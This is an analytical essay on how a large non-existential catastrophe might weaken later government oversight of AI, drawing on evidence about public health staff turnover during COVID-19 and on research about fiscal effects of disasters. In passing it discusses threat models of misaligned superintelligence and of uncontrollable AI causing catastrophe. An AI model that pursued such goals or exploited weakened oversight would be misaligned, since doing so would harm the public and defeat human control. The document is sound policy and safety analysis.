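# How a catastrophe could weaken later oversight of AI: lost state capacity and lost trust

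## The claim that a catastrophe could weaken later AI oversight

AI oversight is the work public bodies do to test AI systems, inspect the companies that develop them, and set and enforce rules. Much of it is new. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test advanced models, are only a few years old. Like older agencies, they depend on money, expert staff, legal powers or the cooperation of companies, and some public trust that they do the job honestly. A large disaster could take away any of these, leaving governments less able to respond if AI later became dangerous.

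The worry concerns sub-existential catastrophes, meaning disasters that kill or disrupt on a very large scale but leave humanity able to recover. A pandemic could be one, or a nuclear exchange, or an accident with AI itself. The claim is a chain with three links:

- A catastrophe lowers the government's capacity to act, or the public's trust in its institutions.
- The loss lasts.
- AI oversight is worse as a result, at the time when people need it.

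All three have to hold. If a ministry loses half its engineers in a pandemic and replaces them within two years, the loss matters for AI only if the dangerous systems arrive in those two years. A loss that lasts for decades doesn't matter either if it is in a part of government that has nothing to do with AI.

### What a government can lose

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions by raising money, employing competent staff, gathering information and enforcing rules. Political scientists usually divide it into fiscal, administrative and legal capacity. Fiscal capacity is the ability to collect taxes, commonly measured as tax revenue as a share of national income. Administrative capacity is the quality of the civil service. Researchers often measure it by asking experts on each country whether officials get their posts on merit and apply the rules impartially, or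 by looking at how well the state does a necessary task, such as counting its population. Legal capacity is the ability to enforce rules and contracts, usually measured by ratings of the courts and the rule of law.

These measures describe whole countries, so they are rather blunt for assessing AI oversight. A body that tests AI models could lose its thirty best people without any visible change in national statistics. Tax revenue can also collapse in a recession while a small agency keeps its budget. More useful measures for AI oversight are the agency's staff turnover, its funding, and what the law lets it demand from a developer.

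Institutional trust is people's expectation that a body such as a regulator or a scientific agency is competent and honest. Surveys measure it by asking how much confidence people have in the body. Unlike a loss of capacity, a fall in trust can be justified. If a health agency gave bad advice during an epidemic, people have good reason to trust it less afterwards. Distrust would be a problem for AI oversight if it went further than the facts support, or if it spread from the agency that failed to others that did not.

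### How much a weakened government would add to the risk

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk factor as a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord's standard example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he estimates that eliminating such wars would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war accounts for about one in sixty, far more than he assigns to asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural risks combined. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022)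 extends the definition to anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe, a description that fits weak AI oversight well.

The simplest way to put a number on a risk factor is to subtract. Let X be an existential catastrophe and let F be the factor, in this case AI oversight that an earlier disaster has left weakened. The size of the factor is

Pr(X given F) − Pr(X given not F).

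The subtraction is informative only if F causes the difference in risk. Countries with weak regulators might also have more reckless companies, for example, which would account for part of the difference. Ord instead compares the world as it is with a world without the factor. This gives the same difference multiplied by the probability of F, so a factor that is unlikely ever to arise adds little to the total risk.

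Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a severe catastrophe before very capable AI arrives, and a 30% chance that such a catastrophe would leave oversight still weak when it does. F, the combination of the two, then has a probability of 3%. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 8% with F and 5% without it, the factor has a size of 3 percentage points. Because F has only a 3% chance of occurring, it adds 0.09 of a percentage point to the total risk, or about 1 in 1,100.

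Ord is wary of arguments of this kind. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if two independent events each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, the chance of both happening is only one in ten thousand. He had found it hard to get a large total probability from such "double catastrophes", though he was open to being shown a better case.

A better case could start from a likelier shock. If the chance of the shock is 90%, which might be fair for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 over several decades, the contribution in the example rises to 0.81 of a percentage point. This makes the big assumption that the milder disaster does as much lasting damage as the severe one. Another case could start from a factor that acts on a very large risk. Ord guessed that the ordinary strain of climate change on governments and international institutions might raise the biggest risks, such as those from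 AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He gives AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so a tenth more would add one percentage point. He said he was only sketching combinations of numbers, but the sketch shows why a fairly mild weakening of government could matter if AI is as dangerous as he thinks.

### Why humanity might not simply recover

This argument assumes that a disaster can do lasting damage to humanity's prospects even if humanity survives. Some people who think about the very long run have denied this. Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, described their view in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* in 2015. In their view, the moral value of the very long-term future outweighs everything else, and humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe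 short of extinction, with its prospects more or less unchanged. Preventing extinction would therefore matter overwhelmingly more than preventing lesser disasters. Beckstead associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two research groups that studied extinction risks.

Beckstead accepted the moral premise for the sake of argument but disputed the factual one. He defined a level 1 event as a continuous chain of events in which hundreds of millions of people die, such as an extreme pandemic, and a level 2 event as a chain that ends in human extinction. For every risk he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, he thought level 1 events much more likely than level 2 events. Even a modest chance of failing to recover from a level 1 event would therefore add substantially to the total risk to humanity's long-term potential.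 He thought a full recovery was significantly more likely than not, but still concluded that, AI aside, the two levels of catastrophe threaten that potential to a broadly similar degree.

Beckstead's main reason for thinking humanity might fail to recover from a catastrophe is that nobody really knows why it has done so well. The scientific, economic and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and the scholars he spoke to disagreed about its causes. The historian David Christian told him that something like industrialisation was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and across generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that it had depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would ever have developed antibiotics or digital computers. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe could destroy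 a scientific culture that would not re-emerge by itself.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but that was in the 1340s, before the rapid progress began. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less, and progress mostly continued. Colin Rust, a reader, commented that the Black Death seems to have helped the surviving peasants of western Europe, whose wages rose as serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that a medieval case is weak evidence of how a similar shock would affect a modern society. That reply is reasonable, but it also leaves him without an example of a disaster that stopped progress.

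The part of his argument most relevant to oversight concerns scientific progress. He supposed that sustained progress requires enough scientists with deep tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues, and that documents do not fully convey. It also requires talented students who learn that skill from their teachers, innovators who turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support all of this work. Only a fairly small number of places are strong in innovative science. A disaster that struck those places hardest might stall science for decades or even end scientific culture. During the stall, another catastrophe could occur, or an authoritarian regime could take root.

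Beckstead then turned to what he called "irrevocable technological mistakes", errors with a powerful technology that no one can undo. He thought such mistakes were more likely in a world with fewer highly capable and well-meaning people, and his leading example was AI. He thought the risk of creating a superintelligent system with misaligned values, meaning goals that conflict with human ones, would be significantly higher if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He considered whether a catastrophe might also help, by warning people to prepare for something worse or by giving them more time before the dangerous technology arrives, and judged that neither benefit outweighed the harm.

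Beckstead wrote about the people who build AI, not the officials who check their work, but it takes only a small inference to extend the argument to those officials. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also a skill that people learn from colleagues, and few people do it for governments, so a government could lose it quite easily.

The difference in scale is a harder problem. Beckstead's catastrophes kill hundreds of millions of people, whereas most of the disasters we can study are far smaller. Rust mentioned the physicist Henry Moseley, one of the many scientists who died in the First World War. Physics went on to have one of its best decades. A discipline with many members in many countries can evidently absorb terrible losses. One office in one government has no such reserves, but whether it would stay weak for long depends on things Beckstead did not discuss, such as who sets its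 budget and whom it can hire.

### Conflict after a catastrophe

A catastrophe could also worsen oversight without reducing any agency's staff. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, describes how this could happen through war.

Tomasik observed that most catastrophes would leave many survivors. In a 2008 survey he cited, the median answer gave a 30% chance that the biggest engineered pandemic would kill more than a million people, and a 2% chance that it would cause extinction. He thought the resulting dislocation would make war more likely. War in turn leads governments to spend heavily on technology and take risks to get it first, and it leaves them too hostile to cooperate. His precedent was the nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project, which employed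 more than 130,000 people, came out of the Second World War; India's nuclear programme grew out of its conflict with China, and Pakistan's out of the harsh terms that followed its war with India in 1971. Countries that feared each other might likewise race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and build whatever crude version they could get to work.

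The nuclear cases support the step from war to hurried development fairly well. Tomasik offered much less support for the step from catastrophe to war, which he treated as likely in general without examining particular disasters. He also listed counterarguments: a common enemy can bring rivals together, and governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another. He expected governments to build AGI or to control whoever did, but private companies have built the leading systems so far, though a government at war could take charge of those companies.

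In 2015 Tomasik added a note withdrawing his support for reducing existential risks other than those from AGI. Some catastrophes might cause outright extinction, and he had become less hopeful that preventing them served people whose only moral aim is to reduce suffering. This reason is unrelated to the link between war and AI, so readers who do not share that aim can judge the conflict argument on its merits.

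If the argument is right, a government could keep its AI testers, budget and statutes and still overrule the testers because a rival was close behind. The usual measures of state capacity would not detect this.

### Slow erosion and single shocks

Beckstead and Tomasik both start with a functioning society that suffers a severe catastrophe. Society may also be weakened well before the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that humans cannot control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions from AI gradually reduces society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

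Her illustration takes place in 2040. Years of AI-generated disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have left people distrustful and economies fragile. Then a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Efforts to restore order fail because people no longer believe what they hear, and governments with crises at home cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

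In Beckstead's argument the shock causes the weakness, whereas Kasirzadeh argues that weakness already present makes the shock fatal. The order matters for interpreting evidence, because if trust in an agency was already falling before a disaster, low trust afterwards does not show what the disaster did. Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path also includes partial recoveries along a downward trend, so a single good year after a disaster would not show that the damage had been repaired.

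Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The example is slightly awkward because the connected world survived COVID-19. The 2040 story is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis behind it.

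Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe a more general pattern in *Disempowerment spirals*. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a continuing threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it, and the reduced capacity lets the threat do more damage. Organised crime can take over a city in this way, by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

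Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). This division applies fairly well to AI oversight. A government that loses its model testers has trouble noticing a dangerous system. One that loses its inspectors or its legal powers may notice the system but be unable to stop it. If citizens or allied governments no longer trust a government, it may have both the knowledge and the powers but get no cooperation. A spiral has a critical threshold beyond which the victim cannot recover without outside help, and Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect the victim to reach it well before losing everything.

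In a spiral, unlike a single large shock, the threat continues and itself blocks recovery. Once a hurricane has passed, nothing about it stops a government from hiring again. Anyone who claims that the damage will last has to name another cause, such as a legislature that never restores the budget or that repeals a statute in anger. A disaster caused by AI could become a spiral if it weakened the agency that oversees AI while the same kind of system stayed in use. A pandemic that weakened the same agency would be a one-off shock with an unlucky side effect. It could still leave society more vulnerable to a different danger, much as people with HIV die of infections that a healthy body would fight off. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think that most existential risks are somewhat like spirals, but they concede that they have no tight argument for this.

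### Evidence from smaller disasters

No society has gone through a global catastrophe and then had to oversee advanced AI, so nobody has observed the whole chain from catastrophe to weaker oversight. There is good evidence that disasters overwhelm governments while they last. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, used 254 responses from experts to single out ten of 302 known hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It lists several traits that these ten share, including the power to overwhelm a society's ability to respond and to erode the trust and cooperation it needs to contain the damage.

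The examples of overwhelmed governments come from real events. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,200 people in 2005 and overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States. The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000, and the World Health Organization and the affected countries responded slowly. The evidence on trust is weaker. The historical example is the Cold War, which shows how distrust affects cooperation between states but not that a disaster creates distrust.

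Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their examples came near the scale of a global catastrophe, which by a common definition kills at least 10% of the world's population. COVID-19 killed around 0.1%. It is still the most useful case for studying whether losses last, because it struck countries that keep good records of agency staffing and budgets and regularly survey public confidence, and because several years have passed since.

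There is no direct evidence on whether AI oversight would be worse when people need it, only inferences from other fields. Most of these inferences apply findings about health agencies to AI agencies, which are younger and smaller and which most people have never dealt with. They also extrapolate from COVID-19, which killed one person in a thousand, to a disaster that might kill a hundred times as many. The larger disaster could do the same kinds of damage on a larger scale, or it could change politics so much that COVID-19 is no guide to it.

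## How agencies lose expert staff

A disaster can kill an agency's experts, exhaust them, pull them away to emergency work, or make them more willing to take a better job elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from state and local health departments in the United States during COVID-19. Nearly half of their staff left within about four years, but the pandemic probably caused only part of that turnover. The departments as a whole did not shrink, but they lost experience, which is harder to measure than headcount and takes longer to replace.

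### Deaths and destroyed offices

A disaster can kill a government's staff, as the earthquake in Haiti did in January 2010. It struck near Port-au-Prince shortly before 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, when many officials were still at work. It destroyed most of the ministry buildings and killed many civil servants, and the survivors had to organise relief without their colleagues, offices or files. Haiti ran most of its administration from the capital, so a local event could disable the national government.

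AI oversight has a similar weakness, because the bodies that test models each work from only a few offices. An earthquake or a nuclear strike in a city where one of them is based could destroy it. Pandemic deaths are spread more evenly, so they would be a minor cause of lost staff. If a pandemic killed 10% of the population, an agency of 200 people would lose about 20. American health departments of that size lose more people than that to resignation and retirement in an ordinary year. The survivors might well leave for other reasons, though.

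### Exhaustion and harassment

Kansas lost 51 of its roughly 150 local health officials, about a third, in the first seventeen months of COVID-19 (Cain, Hunt and colleagues, 2022, *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Most resigned, a few retired early, and one died of COVID-19. Cain and colleagues attribute all 51 departures to the pandemic, which is too strong. Only 32 of the 44 former officials on their first list met their criteria, which excluded people who would have retired anyway and people who had held the job only temporarily.

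Twelve of the former officials explained why they left. They described 80-hour weeks, county commissioners who treated them badly in public, and a sheriff who refused to enforce quarantine orders because he thought they infringed civil liberties. One believed that someone had fed rat poison to her dog and a colleague's after she and the colleague quarantined a group of people. Most had not seriously feared for their safety. Several said that support from the commissioners would have been a key reason to stay. Together, the twelve had 196 years of experience in public health. Eight had jobs when they spoke to the researchers, six of them in public health.

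Burke, Distler and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19*, heard from nine officials in the spring of 2022. Six had been harassed and seven had thought of leaving. Protesters came to one official's home and pushed the door in against a daughter who was there alone. Another official had gone a year and a half without a director of public health nursing.

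These accounts explain how harassment drives people out, but 21 volunteers cannot show how often it did. Lori Tremmel Freeman, who heads the national association of county and city health officials, thought political pressure was behind most departures from leadership posts, according to Governing's *Wave of Departing Public Health Workers Puts America at Risk*. Her view may not apply to statisticians or laboratory technicians, who are less visible to the public than agency leaders and have less reason to expect protests at their homes.

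Hostility can also outlast the emergency. In August 2025 a gunman attacked the Atlanta headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. A year later, Newhouse (2026) reported in *‘We’re still in hell’* that employees were still shaken, and angry at how the agency's leaders had responded.

People who test AI models resemble the technicians more than the health officers, because they work out of sight and give the public no orders. But after a disaster caused by AI, a regulator might have to shut down services that millions of people relied on. Its senior staff would then be in much the same position as a Kansas official enforcing a quarantine.

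### Reassignment to the emergency

An agency can also lose the use of its experts when an emergency takes them away from their usual work. Hare Bork, Robins and colleagues (2022) surveyed nearly 42,000 state and local health staff in late 2021 and early 2022 for *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts Among Public Health Workers*. They found that 72% had worked on COVID-19, fully or partly, at some point since March 2020, but could not tell how much this had damaged other work. *Understanding the mental health and intention to leave of the public health workforce in Canada* reports that Canadian health units suspended services for mothers and children, chronic disease, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections.

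It is less clear whether reassignment also makes people quit. Leider, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Turnover, COVID-19, and Reasons for Leaving and Staying Within Governmental Public Health*, found that 39% of American staff who spent between three-quarters and nearly all of their time on COVID-19 were considering leaving, against 30% of those who spent less than a quarter. After they adjusted for pay, age, job satisfaction and other differences, existing staff who worked on COVID-19 were no more likely to be considering leaving than staff in 2017. Only people whom agencies had hired specifically for the pandemic were more likely to be considering it, with odds 1.74 times as high. But adjusting for job satisfaction may hide part of the effect, because emergency work could have made people want to leave by making them dissatisfied.

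A government with few technical specialists would probably call on its AI staff in an emergency. The people who test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons have skills the government would want during a cyberattack or a pandemic. While they worked on the emergency, the AI agency's testing would stop, even though its staff numbers would stay the same.

### How much of the turnover the pandemic caused

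The most widely cited study of the losses is *The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees* (2023), led by JP Leider of the University of Minnesota. According to the de Beaumont Foundation, a health charity whose president was a co-author, the researchers compared what staff said in 2017 about leaving with who actually left, at agencies that joined a national workforce survey in both 2017 and 2021. *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left their jobs* (McDill, 2023) reports that 46% of the 150,352 employees in 2017 had left by 2021. The share was 74% among those aged 35 or under and 77% among those with five years' service or less.

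This study counts anyone who left their agency as a departure, including a nurse who moved to the next county's health department. Many departing staff may make similar moves. *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover* reports that roughly 31% of staff were considering leaving in 2021. Of all staff, 12% planned to take another government job, in public health or outside it, and 10% planned to work outside government.

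The pandemic does not explain all the departures in Leider's study, which is subtitled "Separations Started Before and Continued Throughout COVID-19". More than two of the roughly four years it covers came before the pandemic, and turnover was already high. Wei, Goodman and Bather (2025), in *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends in State and Local Government Health Employees*, cite an earlier finding that a third of state and local public health staff quit between 2014 and 2017. That is about 13% a year over three years, while Leider's 46% over four years is about 14% a year. If the old rate had continued until March 2020, a rate of about 16% or 17% afterwards would have been enough to reach 46%.

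This comparison is rough because the earlier figure may leave out dismissals and other involuntary departures, in which case the pandemic made even less difference. Some places also fared much worse than the national average. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that turnover in Georgia's health districts rose from 21% in the year before the pandemic to 38% in 2021. Over the whole pandemic, the districts lost 625 nurses, 36 laboratory workers and nine physicians, and they could not fill all the vacancies.

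The study also did not establish why people left. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. governmental public health workforce shrank by half in five years* (2023) notes that the co-authors only speculated that harassment and threats had contributed. The very high departure rates among young and new staff are not by themselves evidence of a pandemic effect, since they change jobs often in ordinary times.

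Leider, Shah and colleagues compared the workforce surveys of 2017 and 2021 and found that the share of staff considering leaving or retiring was almost the same, at 42% and 41%. Hare Bork and colleagues found that 44% of staff in the 2021 survey were considering leaving or retiring within five years, and that about three-quarters of these had begun to think about it since the COVID-19 pandemic started. The three-quarters figure doesn't show that the pandemic made more staff want to leave, because people who have wanted to go for years have mostly gone already, so in any survey many of those still thinking about it will have started recently. Neither survey includes the people who had already left.

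Between the surveys, the share of supervisors, managers and executives who were considering leaving for reasons other than retirement rose from 26% to 33%. Among all staff who wanted to leave, pay was the most common reason, cited by 50%, followed by burnout (41%), a lack of opportunities for advancement (41%) and stress (37%). Burnout was more common among those who had worked on COVID-19 (44%) than among those who had not (34%). The pandemic seems to have added to a problem that low pay had already created.

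Newer figures also point to a modest rise in departures. In *Recent trends in US government healthcare & behavioral health workforce departures*, Fusilier, Stelson and Dill (2026) used a household survey that follows the same people from month to month. Their sample includes staff of public hospitals and veterans' clinics as well as health departments. They estimate that healthcare workers' chance of leaving government employment, normally 8% to 9%, peaked near 10% in 2021/22 and then eased. Among federal health workers, the sharpest increase came later, from 6–7% to about 8% in 2024/25.

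That later increase coincided with the second Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, which removed staff much faster than the pandemic had. By 2026 the CDC had about 30% fewer employees than in the spring of 2025, according to a union-backed analysis in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. Only one of its 11 centre directors from March 2025 remained at the agency, according to New York Times reporting cited in Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say*. The union told ABC News for *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) that Congress still funded about 50 programmes that had hardly any staff. No disaster caused these losses directly, so they are weak evidence of what a catastrophe does to an agency. But they show how quickly a government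 can dismantle its own expertise if it chooses to, and that funding alone does not keep programmes running.

### Why headcount recovers before skill

State and local governments employed 200,629 health staff in March 2020 and 206,452 in March 2023, according to the Census Bureau's annual count, which Wei and colleagues used. They attribute increases in many states to emergency hiring. The Harvard summary's title says the workforce "shrank by half", but this is wrong because it counts departures and leaves out the hiring that health departments did throughout.

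The effect of that hiring is hard to see in the national series. Employment per capita had been growing about 0.4% a year since 2014, and the trend did not change in 2020. In the main analysis, only Colorado, Hawaii and Missouri had a statistically significant rise that began in 2020 or later, while employment in Iowa fell steeply after 2021. The category also includes mental health clinics, visiting nurses and food inspectors, so it could hide a fall in the number of epidemiologists.

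Another count shows much faster growth. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported 239,000 state and local public health workers in 2022, 15% more than in 2019, but Leider, Balio and colleagues found in *Enumeration 2024* (2025) that most of the added workers were temporary. By either count, health departments replaced the people they lost, at least in number.

A hypothetical agency with 200 staff illustrates what such figures can miss. In a normal year, 15% of its staff leave and it hires 30 people, who each need two years to become experienced. It therefore starts each normal year with 30 new hires, about 26 people with one year's service, and about 144 experienced staff. Then, in a shock year, 40% leave, much as in Georgia in 2021, and the agency hires nobody. Afterwards, departures return to 15% and the agency hires 45 people a year, 50% more than before.

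| Start of year | All staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Shock year | 200 | 144 |
| 1st year after | 120 | 102 |
| 2nd | 147 | 102 |
| 3rd | 170 | 87 |
| 4th | 189 | 106 |
| 5th | 206 | 123 |
| 6th | 220 | 137 |
| 7th | 232 | 149 |

Headcount starts to recover immediately, but the number of experienced staff keeps falling until the start of the third year, when the agency already appears to be recovering well. The agency passes 200 employees at the start of the fifth year, but only 123 of them are experienced. The number of experienced staff returns to its old level at the start of the seventh year.

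The reason is simple. Everyone who is experienced today was already on the staff two years ago and has stayed since. With 15% leaving each year, the number of experienced staff E in year t depends on the total staff N two years earlier:

E(t) = 0.85² × N(t − 2) ≈ 0.72 × N(t − 2).

Hiring faster would restore an agency's headcount sooner, but its experience would still take another two years to recover, assuming recruits need two years to learn the job. If they needed three years, the lag would be three years.

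The model understates the loss in some ways. It treats someone with two years' service as equal to someone with twenty, whereas the former officials in the Kansas interviews had worked in public health for an average of 16 years. It also assumes that the agency can train recruits as well as before, even though 87 experienced people have 83 newer colleagues to teach at the start of the third year, when previously 144 had 56. Finally, it leaves out the strain on those who stay. Fusilier and colleagues cite organisational research in which departures increase the remaining staff's workload and so cause more departures, a loop much like the disempowerment spirals that Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe.

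It may be too gloomy in other ways. Former staff can return, and some recruits will have learned most of the job elsewhere. A disaster can also attract people to the work. Howard Koh, a Harvard professor and co-author of the exodus study, told Governing that applications to Harvard's public health school had increased significantly during the pandemic, as they had at other schools. Those applicants would still need to graduate and find a health department that could hire them.

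### What a similar loss would do to AI oversight

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, each have staff in the tens or low hundreds. Health departments employ more than a thousand times as many people. A small team can lose a skill entirely if the few people who have it happen to leave.

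Suppose six specialists test whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the work stops if three or more leave in the same year. If each has an independent 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the work has about a 5% chance of stopping that year. If each has a 40% chance, as in the invented shock year, the chance of the work stopping rises to about 46%. A department of 60 people with the same 40% turnover would have less than a 10% chance of losing at least half its staff. These numbers are also invented, and real departures are not independent. A company may recruit several team members together, or colleagues may follow a manager they admire, so the risk in an ordinary year is probably higher than 5%.

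AI companies can pay these experts far more than government agencies can. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, reports that in 2025 the general federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 and the scale for a small number of senior posts at $250,600. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earned over $500,000, according to a website that collects pay data. Specialists who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The British and European bodies recruit from the same market on public salaries.

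So AI agencies would struggle to keep staff even without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might not widen the gap. A deep recession could lead AI companies to lay people off or cut their pay, which would make a secure government job more attractive. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, similarly argues that recent layoffs in the federal government and the private sector give American states an exceptional chance to hire technical staff. An agency can use such a chance only if it has the money. CAISI is poorly placed to do so because no statute establishes it and a new administration could change its mission.

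Siegel Singh also gives an example of a government that had a legal duty to examine AI but too few people who understood it. In 2023 California's legislature ordered the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used to make or support decisions. The department emailed agency officials twice and reported that there were none. Yet the state's unemployment office used an algorithm to score how likely claims were to be fraudulent, and the state health insurance exchange used automated document processing to help decide who was eligible. Siegel Singh blames a lack of technical staff. A narrow reading of "high-risk" or reluctance to report could also explain the result, but a department with more expertise would have had a better chance of noticing the error.

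### Ways to preserve expertise

Keeping expert staff is the cheapest way to preserve expertise. When Leider, Shah and colleagues asked staff under 50 why they intended to stay, 67% mentioned benefits such as pensions, 60% job stability, 53% flexible working and 50% a good supervisor. An AI agency could offer all of these without matching the salaries AI developers pay. But these are only the reasons staff gave, and nobody tested whether improving these conditions kept more of them. Job stability also stops being a reason to stay once layoffs begin, because staff no longer believe in it.

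An agency could also keep a reserve of outside specialists. The America First Policy Institute proposes one for the US government, whose members would work up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. Its evidence mostly concerns interest in government technical work. Tech Force, a federal programme for technical staff that began in December 2025, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Tech Force fellows serve for one or two years, so in the invented agency they would leave just as they became experienced. They would help with AI testing mainly if they already knew how to do it when they arrived.

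COVID-19 gives some reason for caution about reserves. Hare Bork and colleagues warn that staff hired in a surge may not have the knowledge an emergency requires, and one former Kansas official said the pace was unsustainable even with contact tracers from the state. A reserve of former model testers should do better, since they would know the work. But many of them would by then be working for AI developers. They could not credibly inspect their own employer or its rivals, and in an emergency involving AI their employer would want them too.

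In a secondment, another organisation lends an expert to the government for a fixed period. US agencies can already borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres and share the cost with them. The Pentagon can also borrow from companies. Secondments give an agency access to people it could not hire permanently, and those who return to their employers take some knowledge of government testing with them. The America First Policy Institute wants more such exchanges but offers no evidence that they preserve an agency's skills after a shock. Siegel Singh reports that digital teams inside the federal government recruited skilled workers at less than half the private sector's recruiting cost. This is encouraging for hiring, but it doesn't show how long people stayed or how well an agency coped when they left.

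Finally, a government can pay independent organisations to evaluate models, so that some expertise survives if the agency collapses. The CDC has tried something similar, replacing some of the experts it lost with contractors. Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, told ABC News that the people left running such programmes were working very hard to do "minimal stuff". The CDC turned to contractors after its experts had left, so its experience is a poor guide to what outside evaluators could do alongside a functioning agency. An AI agency that relied on outside evaluators would still need enough experts of its own to choose tests and recognise bad ones.

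## How catastrophes strain the budgets of regulators

Regulators need money to keep experts, and a disaster can reduce their budgets. Tax revenue falls in the recession that follows, while relief, rebuilding and interest on new debt take a larger share of spending. Then emergency money, which may have covered the gap for a few years, runs out. The clearest evidence comes from local health departments in the United States, which lost about a fifth of their workforce after the 2008 recession. The national governments that fund AI oversight can borrow through most disasters, and an AI agency costs them very little. But they might still cut its budget along with everything else, or freeze salaries, which would make it harder for the agency to attract staff.

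### Public debt after crises and disasters

Banking crises badly damage public finances. In *The Aftermath of Financial Crises*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) examined public debt after 13 severe crises, from Spain's in 1977 to Colombia's in 1998. Within three years, debt had risen by an average of 86% after adjusting for inflation. It rose mainly because tax revenue collapsed as economies shrank and because many governments spent heavily to fight the recession. Bank rescues contributed less than people commonly assumed.

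The 86% figure measures how much debt grew, not how burdensome it became. Debt that rose from 20% to 37% of national income would have grown by about 86%, and most rich countries could easily carry debt at that level.

Natural disasters have a smaller effect, at least at the scale researchers can study. *How Do Governments Respond after Catastrophes* (Melecky and Raddatz, 2011) used annual data from high- and middle-income countries between 1975 and 2008. It counted a disaster as large if it affected at least 0.5% of the population, did damage worth at least 0.5% of national income, or killed more than one person in 10,000. After floods, droughts, storms and extreme temperatures, budget deficits grew by about 25%, so a country with a deficit of 4% of national income would borrow about another 1% of national income. After earthquakes and other geological disasters, the average deficit did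 not change significantly.

Poorer countries accounted for most of the increase. In high-income countries, spending and revenue both rose after floods and storms, and the deficit did not change significantly. *Natural Hazards and Fiscal Drought*, which uses physical measures of each disaster's intensity, also attributes the rise in debt after disasters mainly to emerging and developing economies.

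Credit and insurance affect how well a government copes. Melecky and Raddatz found that after disasters, deficits grew by 75% in countries with well-developed financial systems and by only 10% elsewhere. The larger deficits were probably a sign of strength, since these governments could borrow to pay for relief and their economies suffered no significant loss on average. Where insurance was common, private insurers paid for much of the rebuilding. The World Bank's *Financial development can boost fiscal response after disasters* reports that deficits did not grow in those countries but grew by 15% where insurance was scarce.

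It is less clear whether existing debt makes a disaster worse. Melecky and Raddatz found that countries with more debt did not suffer larger losses, perhaps because lenders had trusted those countries enough to let them borrow heavily. But other researchers at the World Bank found greater economic losses in countries whose public debt exceeded 50% of national income.

We can infer little about a pandemic from these findings. Melecky and Raddatz put epidemics in a mixed category with famines, insect plagues and transport accidents, and the fall in deficits they found after such events probably reflects that mixture. A catastrophe that struck every country at once would also affect the lenders. Reinhart and Rogoff warned that in a global crisis many countries would find it harder to borrow abroad or to recover by exporting more.

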